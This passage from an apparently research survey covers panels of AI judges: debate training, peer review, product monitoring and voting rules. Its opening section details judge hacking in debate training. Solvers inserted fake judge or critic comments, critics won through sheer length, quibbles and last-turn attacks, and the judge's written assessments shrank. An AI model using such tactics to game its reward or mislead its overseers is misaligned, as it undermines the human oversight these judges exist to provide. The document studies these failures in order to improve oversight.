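Without a critic, eight rulings did not prevent judge hacking. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

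With a critic, the judge stayed about as accurate as before for much longer, and the solver kept most of what it had learned. Taking eight votes from one judge had not achieved this. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the rewards. The lasting accuracy matters more in practice than the modest difference in peaks, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

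The critic could hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote at great length and won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, though they left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. A more varied panel might not have helped much, because a bias toward length seems to be common. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, summaries grew longer under every reward model in the group trained on human preferences between summaries.

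Even with a word limit, the critic learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight rulings but rarely a majority. Kenton and colleagues averaged the rulings to get a smoother reward, so the critic was rewarded for each ruling it won. A majority verdict would have given the quibbles almost no reward, but it would also have made the reward less smooth, and they did not test it.

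Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge resisted hacking better with a critic than without one, and better still when the solver could answer the critic. When it could answer, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and one critique. A developer with a weak judge could therefore add another round of debate instead of another judge.

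### Other training runs, and the missing panel

In Wells, Velja and colleagues' *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026), the solver's accuracy rose throughout, but the critic learned to exploit the judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or another copy of Qwen. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In longer debates, it sometimes agreed with the solver at first and attacked only in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The small judge soon rejected many correct solutions.

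The stronger judge was almost perfect at the start and also declined, but more slowly. These results come from a single random seed. They suggest that a better judge can delay hacking but not prevent it when the rules reward a critic only for attacking. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, and propose penalizing critics for baseless objections or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. Using a panel under the same rules would not change the critic's incentive.

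Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitated training by selecting the most successful of many sampled solutions and critiques. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge preferred raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy, and adding a critic largely fixed this. Selecting the most effective critiques made no clear difference. For some of these results, the researchers used three AI judges, but ran each one separately and averaged the outcomes afterwards.

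*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports a toy experiment from 2026 that comes nearer to comparing debate with a group of judges. A small classifier had to name an image from four of its 36 squares. As a lone adviser became better at choosing squares that swayed the classifier, its answers became less accurate, while the answers that won debates did not. Yet debate did at most 2.9% better than an ensemble of the same classifier looking at many random sets of squares. Each random set supplied new evidence that nobody had picked to mislead. Judges who all read one transcript lack that advantage.

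Training the classifier made a far larger difference. When trained and tested on random squares, it identified handwritten digits correctly 60.6% of the time. When trained and tested on squares that an adviser had chosen to win its approval, it was right 95.8% of the time. This is a good result for a single judge, but the training used the correct label for every image, and developers would not have correct answers to the questions that debate is meant for.

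Earlier debate training also relied on one judge. In Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the judge learned alongside the debaters, and its accuracy did not clearly improve. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, had more success after first training a judge to report sensible confidence. Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that an earlier AI judge had ruled for a lone arguer about 90% of the time, whichever side the arguer took.

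None of these runs rewarded debaters with the combined verdict of different judges, so the case for a panel in debate training rests on theory and on the reward-model experiments. Those experiments suggest that different judges would slow reward hacking but not end it. In a Google DeepMind post about their paper, Kenton and colleagues say they expect strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward to find its flaws, and a panel whose members never change is also a fixed source.

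A direct test would need only a small change to their design. The researchers could ask four models from different companies for two rulings each, instead of asking one model for eight, and compare averaged with majority verdicts. They could then use the answer key to check whether the solver's accuracy held up for longer.

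## Panels applied to real work: peer review, product monitoring and code

Developers and researchers have given panels of AI judges practical jobs, none of which involves judging debates. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students, uses panels to look for faulty responses from its products, but it measured their accuracy on invented test cases. Studies of peer review and programming lessons ran panels on existing conference submissions and high-school students' programs, so the verdicts affected nobody. A committee of models that checks database queries has worked only on questions that researchers wrote for the experiment.

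### Eight AI reviewers on a conference committee

At machine-learning conferences, several reviewers read each paper separately, the authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper and an area chair decides whether to accept it. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller, Wei and colleagues (2026) had up to eight AI models go through these stages for 1,404 papers submitted to six conferences between 2021 and 2025. The models came from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi. The researchers compared the results with the human judgments recorded at each stage.

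Individually, the models' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did, and Kimi K3's agreed best. But all eight models together scored papers only about as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, probably because their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. That correlation fits the laboratory measurements of shared errors. Even combined, the eight reviews left out 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

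Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that when the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. In a separate test, nine AI models acted as area chairs. All nine opposed the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read the AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. This test favored the human reviews, because the conference had those reviews when it made its decisions.

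Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the reviewers had missed and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. They consider AI reviews useful for raising concerns but advise against letting a panel score papers without a person involved.

All these figures measure how closely the AI reviewers agree with people, not how accurately they judge a paper. The main measure of missed weaknesses gives no credit for flaws that only the AI reviewers found. If eight models marked a paper down for a real flaw that people had overlooked, their low scores would count as a shared error.

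Human reviews are also an inconsistent standard for judging models. In a 2021 experiment at the NeurIPS conference, a second human committee reversed 23% of decisions (*When Reviews Gate Access*, 2026). *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared the three reviews of each of 36,464 papers submitted to another conference, ICLR. One reviewer's ratings correlated at only 0.20 with the average of the other two. Most of the twenty AI models in that study predicted the average of two reviewers better than a third reviewer did. Random disagreement among people can't explain why eight models did no better than three people, since the human reviewers were measured against the same inconsistent standard. A preference that human reviewers share and the models lack could explain some of that result.

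In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) question whether human reviews deserve to be the standard. On every measure they could construct, they found AI reviews better than reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. Of two other comparisons they cite, one favoured human reviewers at a medical journal and the other favoured AI at a cardiology journal. These results concern the quality of individual reviews, so they support using a good AI reviewer more than using a panel. In the largest deployment they mention, the AAAI-26 conference added a single AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

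Planting errors in papers lets a researcher test reviewers without relying on anyone's opinion. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information.

Pooling helped much more here than in the conference study, at least partly because an error counted as found if any one system reported it. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the combined list may also have contained many of them. Still, the two studies suggest that a panel adds more when its members look for specific, checkable faults than when they give a paper an overall score.

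### Monitoring a school product

MagicSchool's monitors also look for specific faults. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 of them, each an AI judge with written instructions for spotting one problem, such as a false claim or a failure to respond to a student in distress. The monitors examine responses afterwards and send suspected faults to human analysts, while a separate system moderates conversations as they happen. Most of the flags were false alarms. A second AI model rechecked 140,000 flags from a six-month period and failed to confirm 94% of them.

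To reduce the false alarms, the company began running the same judge up to five times on a response and raising a flag only if every run found a fault. The runs stop as soon as one finds no fault, so a sound response usually needs little more than one run. Split verdicts go into a separate record with lower priority. At the same time, the company also chose a judge model for each monitor and rewrote most of the instructions so that judges would report only clear, serious faults.

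On 2,482 invented test cases, the old monitors raised 4,002 flags, 24 of them correct. The new ones raised 88, 43 of them correct. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, rose from 0.6% to 49%. The new monitors also caught all 570 cases in a separate set of deliberately obvious failures. Because the company had adjusted the monitors using the same 2,482 cases, the improvement on real conversations may be smaller.

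Repeated runs can explain only part of the improvement. Requiring more runs to agree removes flags but cannot add any, so something else must have raised the number of correct flags from 24 to 43, such as the new instructions, the new judge models or the different procedures used in the two audits. When Rohlfs and colleagues changed only the number of runs, from one to three, three of the monitors raised about 40% fewer flags on average. If all 21 monitors had dropped that share of their flags, and every dropped flag had been false, precision would have risen from 0.6% to only 1%.

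Five monitors ended up with a single run. One of these, which checks whether the language suits a student's grade, went from flagging 11.3% of the test cases to none. Rohlfs and colleagues did not measure each change separately, but their records suggest that the rewritten instructions were the main cause of the improvement.

This is expected, because repeated runs of one model remove only random errors. A 40% drop means about 60% of flags remained after two more runs, whereas almost none would have remained if each run had been wrong at random. Some judges have even less random error to remove. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) ran one judge eight times on each of 774 cases in which an AI agent had left work unfinished, to decide whether the agent had admitted it. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases.

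A different model might have removed more of MagicSchool's false alarms, since the second model rarely confirmed a flag. But the flags it rechecked came from other cases, so the 94% and the 40% aren't directly comparable. Rohlfs and colleagues considered panels of different models but expected the gain to be too small to justify the extra complexity.

### How many votes to require

The number of votes a panel should require depends on the costs of the two kinds of error and on how common faults are. Suppose a false alarm costs *A* and a missed fault costs *M*, and let *p* be the probability, given the votes, that an item is faulty. Raising a flag has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and staying silent has an expected cost of *pM*. A flag is therefore worth raising when

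$$p>\frac{A}{A+M}$$

If a missed fault is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose five judges vote, their errors are independent, and each is right 80% of the time whether or not the item is faulty. Each vote for a fault multiplies the odds of a fault by four, and each vote against divides them by four. The table gives the probability that the item is faulty.

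| Votes for a fault, out of five | If half of all items are faulty | If one item in a thousand is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 80% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 50.6% |

When half of all items are faulty, two of five votes are enough to justify a flag, but when only one in a thousand is faulty, all five are needed, even if the relative harm of misses and false alarms is unchanged. Unanimity can be the right rule for a monitor even if missing a fault is much worse than raising a false alarm, because sound items are so common that false alarms would otherwise far outnumber the real faults.

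This calculation can fail when judges make the same errors. Suppose badly worded instructions make all five judges report a fault in the same 2% of sound items. If one item in a thousand is faulty, a unanimous flag is then correct only 1.6% of the time instead of 50.6%, which is too low to justify raising it. Requiring more judges to agree unanimously would make this worse, because they would miss more real faults and still raise the same false alarms. Rewriting the instructions would help, as it seems to have done at MagicSchool.

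In other jobs, a single vote should be enough to keep an item. Researchers selecting studies for a systematic review, which gathers all the evidence on a question, don't want to miss a relevant one. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes an earlier project that kept a paper if any of its AI judges wanted it. This found more relevant papers but also let in more irrelevant ones. The AI judges in the 2026 study agreed on most papers but weren't very accurate, so no rule for combining their votes could gain much.

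### When a wrong approval costs more

An AI model can turn an ordinary question, such as which customers spend more than average, into a database query. A wrong query may run normally and return a wrong figure that nobody notices, whereas a good query that a judge rejects goes to a person for checking. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, therefore tested committees that accept a query only if every member approves it.

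Six open models each wrote queries for 82 questions about an invented online shop. The same six served as judges, in every possible committee of one to six members. A query counted as correct if it gave the same results as a human-written query on ten different databases.

Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best committees of two or three still accepted nearly all the correct queries, and somewhat less than 60% of the wrong ones. Committees of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more of the correct ones.

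Adding a judge to a committee that must agree unanimously to accept a query can only turn acceptances into rejections, so larger committees are bound to approve fewer wrong queries. To see whether committees also became better at telling correct queries from wrong ones, Ullah and Serwadda subtracted the share of wrong queries accepted from the share of correct ones accepted. The best single judges scored just under 0.4, and the best pairs and trios scored only slightly higher. The large committees were safer mainly because they were stricter, and a single judge with stricter instructions might have done about as well. Ullah and Serwadda did not test that or majority voting.

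Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, studied judges that approve too readily. They had 14 AI models check feedback that AI models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most judges approved more than 96% of the good feedback but rejected less than 25% of the bad. The problem didn't show in overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was bad, so a judge that approved everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

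A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the bad feedback. Jain and colleagues proposed a "minority veto", which rejects a piece of feedback if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. This caught 30.9% of the bad feedback and still approved 95.5% of the good. No veto could have caught more than 74%, because all 14 judges missed the other 26%.

By these figures, about 75 of every 1,000 pieces of feedback are bad. The four-vote veto catches about 23 of these and rejects about 42 good ones. If one rejection were enough, the panel would catch up to 55 bad pieces but might reject nearly 390 good ones, because all 14 judges approved only about 58% of the good feedback. The stricter rule would be clearly worthwhile only if approving a bad piece did at least eleven times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

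Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold. They wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was good, and they found a method that did this more accurately than any vote. It uses human labels on some models' feedback to measure how often each judge approves good and bad feedback, then corrects the judge's approval rate for a new model. If a judge approves 96% of good feedback and 75% of bad, and approves 94.4% of the new model's feedback, then about 92% of that feedback is good. The largest error in these estimates was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the minority veto. The method doesn't identify which pieces of feedback are bad, so it could not supply a verdict on an individual debate.

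### Material written to win approval

Nobody wrote the school product's responses, the database queries or the programming feedback to deceive a judge. Even so, all 14 of Jain and colleagues' judges missed a quarter of the bad feedback. Training would reward debaters for finding such blind spots.

Conference papers are a partial exception, because their authors want reviewers to accept them. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that asking an AI model to rewrite a paper could significantly raise the scores AI reviewers gave it. It also reports that AI reviewers agreed with one another too much, so a rewrite that raises one reviewer's score may well raise the others'. But an author might try this a few times before submitting, while a debater in training gets thousands of attempts.

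An adversary could easily exploit MagicSchool's rule, because a single pass is enough to clear a response. If each run has an independent 30% chance of passing a harmful response, at least one of five runs will pass it 83% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues say the rule would be unsuitable for moderating live conversations. Requiring every judge's approval gives better protection. Three judges who each have an independent 30% chance of approving the response would all approve it 2.7% of the time, though shared weaknesses would raise that figure.

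None of these panels heard an opponent argue that the work was faulty. Some of the bad programming feedback may have got past all 14 judges because nobody pointed out the mistake. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, adding a critic protected the judge where eight rulings without a critic had not. The panels' results therefore can't show how often their members would share an error after hearing both sides.

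Debate also leaves less room for strict voting rules. A monitor can raise no alert and a database committee can send a query to a person, but a debate used for training normally needs a winner. If both answers are equally likely, wrong rulings are equally harmful either way, and the judges are equally competent and independent, the best rule is again a majority vote.

Requiring judges to agree would leave many debates undecided. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) used AI judges to decide which of two AI systems was better, in 23 comparisons where people had a clear preference. When one of the cheaper judges needed a second judge to agree, it reached a conclusion in only eight of the 23 comparisons, seven of which matched the human preference. Even agreement among many more judges can be a poor guide to what people prefer. The same paper cites a finding that when twelve judges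 all agreed on which of two replies was better, they matched the human vote only 60.6% of the time.

A stricter rule makes more sense when one of the two answers is much more dangerous to accept by mistake. In a debate about whether an AI system is safe to release, a developer could release the system only if every judge accepts the case for doing so. The database committee applies the same rule to queries, and its results suggest that such a panel would also hold back some safe systems.

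## Disagreement between judges as information

Under a unanimity rule, any dissent is a reason to stop, while a majority vote discards it. Neither rule considers why the judges disagreed, although the reason often determines what a developer should do next.

### Four reasons for a split vote

Suppose a hundred judges read a debate about where a traveller should go on vacation, and sixty choose Bali while forty choose Alaska. At least four explanations fit this vote.

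The judges may have made random errors. If each had an independent 60% chance of choosing the better place, and the two places seemed equally good beforehand, the vote makes Bali about 99.97% likely to be better. In that case, the forty votes for Alaska are noise, and the developer can follow the majority.

They may also have known different things. Perhaps the forty had heard that the expedited passport service is closed this month. In that case, the forty are right, and most of the others would switch if somebody told them.

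The judges may also have disagreed because the question was ambiguous. If nobody gave a date for the trip, sixty judges may have pictured January and forty July. Both groups can be right about the trip they had in mind, and adding the date would lead most of them to agree.

Finally, the judges may value different things. If sixty judges would rather swim and forty would rather see glaciers, no further fact will settle the disagreement, and the vote only measures their preferences.

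The majority verdict is Bali in all four cases. Averaging the judges' probabilities also hides the difference. The average for Bali is 60% both when every judge is 60% sure of Bali and when sixty judges are certain of Bali and forty are certain of Alaska.

A developer can often find the cause of a disagreement by going back to the judges. If the errors were random and all hundred judges voted again, about 48 would change their answers. Judges who disagree about values would mostly give the same answers. Telling everyone what the minority knows tests whether the disagreement came from missing information, and rewording the question tests whether it came from ambiguous wording.

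Judges can also explain their votes. *ToxiREX* (2026) describes annotators who labelled online comments on several questions about toxicity and then reviewed the cases where they differed. They had given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected slips and counted different but compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and the annotators usually accepted the other reading of the comment as valid.

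Different causes of disagreement call for different remedies. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on interviews and earlier research, recommends feedback, retraining or removal for annotators who ignore their instructions, and better instructions where the existing ones are unclear. A developer who blames judges for an unclear question may dismiss good judges. The paper also distinguishes unclear instructions from items that don't contain enough information for anyone to label them. A debate lacks that information when the decisive point never comes up.

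Methods for estimating judges' accuracy can rate competent judges as inaccurate because their values differ from the majority's. *NUTMEG* (2025) points out that existing models of annotator competence treat the consensus answer as correct, so they may discard valid answers from a smaller group. Its own model estimates a separate answer for each group while still filtering out careless mistakes.

The same problem can affect the choice of a single AI judge. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether an AI judge can replace human annotators, and applies it to simulated annotators split into a larger and a smaller group with different views. An AI that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. When the annotators hardly agreed, even an AI that answered at random could pass. A developer who chooses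 a judge by its agreement with pooled human labels may therefore choose the majority's values without meaning to.

### Splits among ideal judges

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, worked out how often judges disagree when they meet all of Condorcet's assumptions. If *n* independent judges are each right with probability *p*, the probability of at least one dissenting vote is

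$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

Five judges who are each right 80% of the time, and who err independently, will split on 67% of questions, although the majority will be right on 94%. Frequent splits therefore don't show that a panel is failing, but a 3-2 majority is less likely to be right than a 4-1 majority.

| Vote | How often it occurs | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 32.8% | 99.9% |
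| 4–1 | 41.6% | 98.5% |
| 3–2 | 25.6% | 80.0% |
| Any | 100% | 94.2% |

A lone dissenter barely lowers the chance that the majority is right, but a 3–2 vote gives the developer no more information than a single judge's verdict would.

Sasahara and colleagues mostly study "visible dissent," meaning at least two votes on each side. Visible dissent becomes more common as the panel grows, even though the majority becomes more reliable. With twenty judges who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet visible dissent appears in about 61% of cases. With fourteen judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 93.8% of cases and visible dissent appears in about 95%.

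As judges are added, visible dissent eventually becomes more common than a correct majority only if each judge's chance of being right, *p*, is below 80%. Each added judge multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)) and the chance of a nearly unanimous vote by roughly *p*, and these factors are equal at *p* = 0.8. Accuracy keeps rising with more judges on both sides of this boundary, so it is no reason to stop adding them. The boundary is mainly useful to developers for anticipating how often judges will disagree and for avoiding alarm among users who see the individual verdicts.

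Developers can also use the model to check whether judges are independent. If a panel splits less often than independent judges would, its members may be making the same errors. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall a dissent deficit. They warn that easy questions and differences in competence can also cause one, so developers have to account for those first.

### What unanimity is worth

Kohli's nine AI judges disagreed much less often than independent judges of the same average accuracy would have. On the MNLI questions, all nine were right on the same question about ten times as often as they would have been if independent, partly because some questions were easier than others.

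Kohli reports that these judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 questions and right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on 99.99%. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning that the verdict might be wrong, but unanimity was weak evidence that it was right.

Ambiguous sentences may again account for some of the unanimous "errors". *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), which concerns the same kind of task, argues for treating competing readings of a sentence as part of the answer. On that view, nine judges who all choose the same reading may have missed the ambiguity, even if most people would choose that reading too.

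A panel can also overrule a correct warning from one of its members. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested AI judges on claims for which the evidence conflicted. Even when the judges had a label for conflicting evidence, the majority of a three-judge panel took a side in 18.7% of these cases. In almost half of those failures, one judge had correctly reported the conflict but was outvoted. Recording a conflict whenever any judge reported one reduced the failure rate to 10.0%, but this rule will also label some clear cases as conflicting. It can't help when no judge notices the conflict, which was common when the judges had no label for it. Without the label, all three judges took a side in 71% of the conflicting cases in one set of claims.

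Discussion between judges can completely remove the warning that their disagreement provides. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven AI judges from different companies decide whether programs were correct. They voted first separately and then over three rounds in which they saw one another's verdicts and reasons. In the separate votes on the 600 programs, the majority was right 65.3% of the time after a 4–3 split and 85.5% otherwise.

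Shu could follow 291 of the programs through all the rounds. The share with a unanimous verdict rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after a single round of discussion, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Before the discussion, at least one judge had dissented from about two-thirds of the panel's wrong verdicts, but by the third round every wrong verdict was unanimous.

Persuasion explains little of this rise in unanimity. Judges who reconsidered the program without seeing anyone else's verdict produced about 80% of the same rise, and those who saw the others' real verdicts but no reasons produced about 92%. These results strengthen the case for recording votes before judges confer, or even reconsider, because later agreement may add almost no new evidence. The 291 programs were also easier than average, because Shu had to drop any program for which a judge's reply was unreadable,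 and this happened most often on contested ones.

### Escalation

If disagreement marks the verdicts most likely to be wrong, a developer can send those cases to a better judge and accept the other verdicts. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. Its system starts with a cheap AI judge. If that judge isn't confident enough, a stronger one takes the case, and if no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

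The developer chooses a tolerable rate of disagreement with people, α, and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. The procedure then finds a confidence threshold λ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$P(\text{verdict matches the human majority}\mid \text{confidence}\ge\lambda)\ge 1-\alpha$$

To find λ, the developer collects a sample of cases that people have already judged. Starting from a very strict threshold, the developer counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases it accepts, and calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. If this limit is below α, the developer loosens the threshold slightly and repeats the test, stopping when the limit is no longer below α. The developer then uses the last threshold that passed. With several judges, each gets its own threshold.

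In one test, the system compared replies that chatbots had given to real users, and its target was to agree with people 85% of the time. GPT-4, the strongest judge, agreed with people about 78% of the time when it had to rule on every case. The full system ruled on 63.2% of cases and met its target in 91% of a thousand trials. GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of the verdicts, and two cheaper models supplied the rest.

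Jung and colleagues computed the confidence score by simulating a panel of annotators. They showed each judge a few examples of one person's past preferences and had it predict the next one, then repeated this with examples from other people and averaged the predictions. On one set of comparisons, this halved the typical gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people. But most of that improvement also appeared when the examples had random labels, so varying the prompt mattered more than imitating particular people. Using five simulated annotators instead of one let the judge decide only about two percentage points more of the cases, at more than four times the cost.

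This is better evidence for escalation than for a panel, because the system never compares different judges' verdicts on the same case to decide whether to trust them. The system guarantees only agreement with most people, who may be wrong, and only on the cases it rules on. The guarantee requires human verdicts on a sample from the same source as the new cases, although in tests it still held when Jung and colleagues used samples from one group of chatbots to set thresholds for another. Debaters in training would be a harder test, because they learn to produce arguments that a judge confidently gets wrong.

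People also disagreed more about the cases that the system declined to decide. On average, 81.5% sided with the majority in those cases, compared with 90.2% in the others. Escalating a case to a stronger judge can help if the difficulty is a lack of knowledge, but if people disagree because of their values, it just replaces several people's values with one person's.

Even on factual questions, the second judge may be no better than the vote. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three AI models from different companies answered 1,754 questions and discussed them. They ended in a two-to-one split on 39.1% of the questions, and the lone dissenter was right in 25.5% of those splits. The paper attributes this to correlated errors, but a lone dissenter would be right about as often among three independent judges choosing between two answers if each judge were right about 75%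 of the time.

They then tried asking another AI model to read the discussion and overrule the majority where necessary. Only 42.7% of its reversals were improvements, so overall accuracy fell by 1.37 percentage points. They had more success with a small statistical model trained on features of the discussion, such as whether the dissenter kept the same position and raised new arguments; 81.2% of its reversals were improvements. But this model needed past cases with known answers, and they tuned its cut-off separately for each set of questions, so it may do less well on new ones.

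A developer may sometimes do better by escalating to a different kind of evidence. One alternative in Shu's experiment was to replace a judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of a program's tests. Shu tried this for each of the seven judges on each of the 291 programs, making 2,037 substitutions in all. Before the discussion, eight substitutions changed the panel's verdict. All eight corrected it, but they involved only two programs. After the discussion, none changed a verdict. The vote was 4–3 on ten programs before the first round, two after it, and none after the second.

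### Keeping the whole distribution

When judges disagree for good reasons, a developer may want a model that predicts each person's verdict. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) builds one from data in which people from different groups labelled the same kinds of items. The user decides how many jury seats go to people with particular characteristics. For each new item, the model repeatedly fills those seats with people from the data and predicts how each would vote. It outputs the average verdict of a typical jury and charts showing how the jurors differed. A model trained in the standard way on pooled labels also reflects a mixture of people, but that mixture depends on who happened to do the labelling.

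*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) keeps the disagreement without needing to know who the judges were. Its model learns a range of possible scores for each answer and how likely each score is. A wide range can reveal hidden context that a single score would conceal. Hidden context is anything that affects people's preferences but that the model can't see, such as their differing aims.

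It also lets a developer avoid answers that some people strongly dislike. Suppose everyone gives one answer a score of 0.6, while a second gets 1 from 60% of people and 0 from the rest. Both average 0.6. A cautious rule might instead rate each answer by the highest score that at least 80% of people would give it or exceed. That score is 0.6 for the first answer and 0 for the second, so the rule prefers the first. Siththaranjan and colleagues link hidden context to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and propose cautious rules of this kind as a partial remedy.

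Later work has developed both ideas. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a jury of personal reward models. To avoid training a separate model for every person, it learns a small number of shared scoring functions *V*<sub>k</sub> and represents person *n* as a mixture of them:

$$r_n(x)=\sum_k w_{nk}V_k(x)$$

Here *r*<sub>n</sub>(*x*) is the score that person *n* is predicted to give answer *x*, and the weights *w*<sub>nk</sub> are specific to that person. This approach needs less data per person than a separate model would, but it can represent an unusual view only if some mixture of the shared functions comes close to it.

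*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses a problem with learning a range of scores from comparisons, which is that different ranges can produce the same comparison result. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the two may be of similar quality with little disagreement about either, or A may be much better on average while opinions of both vary widely. The paper adds rough labels such as "good", "normal" and "bad" to help tell these cases apart. Existing data rarely include such labels. Other AI models can supply them, but errors those models share could then distort the estimate of how much people disagree.

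All these methods predict people's verdicts from past examples. They could help a developer decide whose views a panel should represent, and they could replace a judge model that gives only one blended verdict. They offer less protection against a new argument that misleads everyone, since the training data would contain no sign of disagreement about it.

### Holding back from action

Disagreement between judges can be a reason to delay a decision. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell propose falling back on a broadly reasonable action or further deliberation. They argue that delay may not be the best choice but is hopefully safe, because it leaves the world as it would be without a powerful AI system. They acknowledge exceptions. For example, a driver whose brakes have failed may not know whether to swerve left or right around an obstacle, but has to choose quickly.

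The downside of delay depends on how much disagreement triggers it. If a developer waited whenever any of the five ideal judges in the earlier table dissented, it would delay 67% of decisions, and the majority would have been right in 91% of those. Waiting only after a 3–2 vote would delay 26% of decisions and reduce the share of all decisions that the developer gets wrong from 5.8% to 0.7%. With Kohli's judges, waiting after any dissent would delay 68% of decisions, and 9% of the remaining ones would still be wrong.

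Delay can also favour one side. If one debater argues for a change and the other against it, a rule that blocks the change if any judge dissents lets the second debater win by persuading a single judge. This may be acceptable when the change is the release of a dangerous AI system, but it is a poor rule when the change is a repair to a system already causing harm, because inaction is then riskier. The developer therefore has to decide in advance which option counts as safe on each kind of question.

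More deliberation helps mainly when it can remove the cause of the disagreement, such as a missing fact that judges can look up or an unclear question that someone can clarify. It may not resolve a disagreement about values, and someone will eventually need the authority to settle it.

### Giving the dissent back to the debaters

A dissenting judge may have noticed something that neither debater discussed. An obvious next step would be to give the debaters the dissenter's reasons and let them argue about the new point. No published experiment appears to have tried this, although several include parts of it.

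In Carro and colleagues' experiment, AI judges shared their main points with one another after a debate, but the debaters could not respond. Under the instructions published with *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debaters must answer the judge's questions in later rounds, in whatever way best supports their own side. A judge can therefore raise doubts for the debaters to address, though no panel votes first.

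*Reasoning Jury* comes closer on the judges' side. Its moderator asks judges with unresolved disagreements to defend or concede specific points. The moderator can't see the problem or the reasoning under review, which is meant to keep it from acting as an extra judge and silencing views it thinks are wrong. The judges argue only with each other, and the AI that wrote the reasoning doesn't take part.

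Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, studied disagreement between the debaters instead. Two AI models that had given different answers to an expert-level question found the exact premise or step where they differed, discussed it, and could adopt each other's answer. A weaker AI judge then reached the right answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

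Part of that gain may come from trusting the stronger models. In Jiang and colleagues' theoretical model, the judge nearly always accepts the two models' answer when they agree, so accuracy depends mainly on whether they agree on the correct answer. They assume that the models are generally honest and say that a dishonest one could defeat either method. The result supports concentrating on the point in dispute, but it doesn't show that a judge's dissent would help debaters find that point.

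The Delphi method is an older precedent from outside AI. As *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) describes it, a group of experts answers several rounds of questionnaires, with controlled feedback between rounds. A version for debate could collect the judges' votes separately, pass the dissenters' reasons anonymously to both debaters, and hold one more round.

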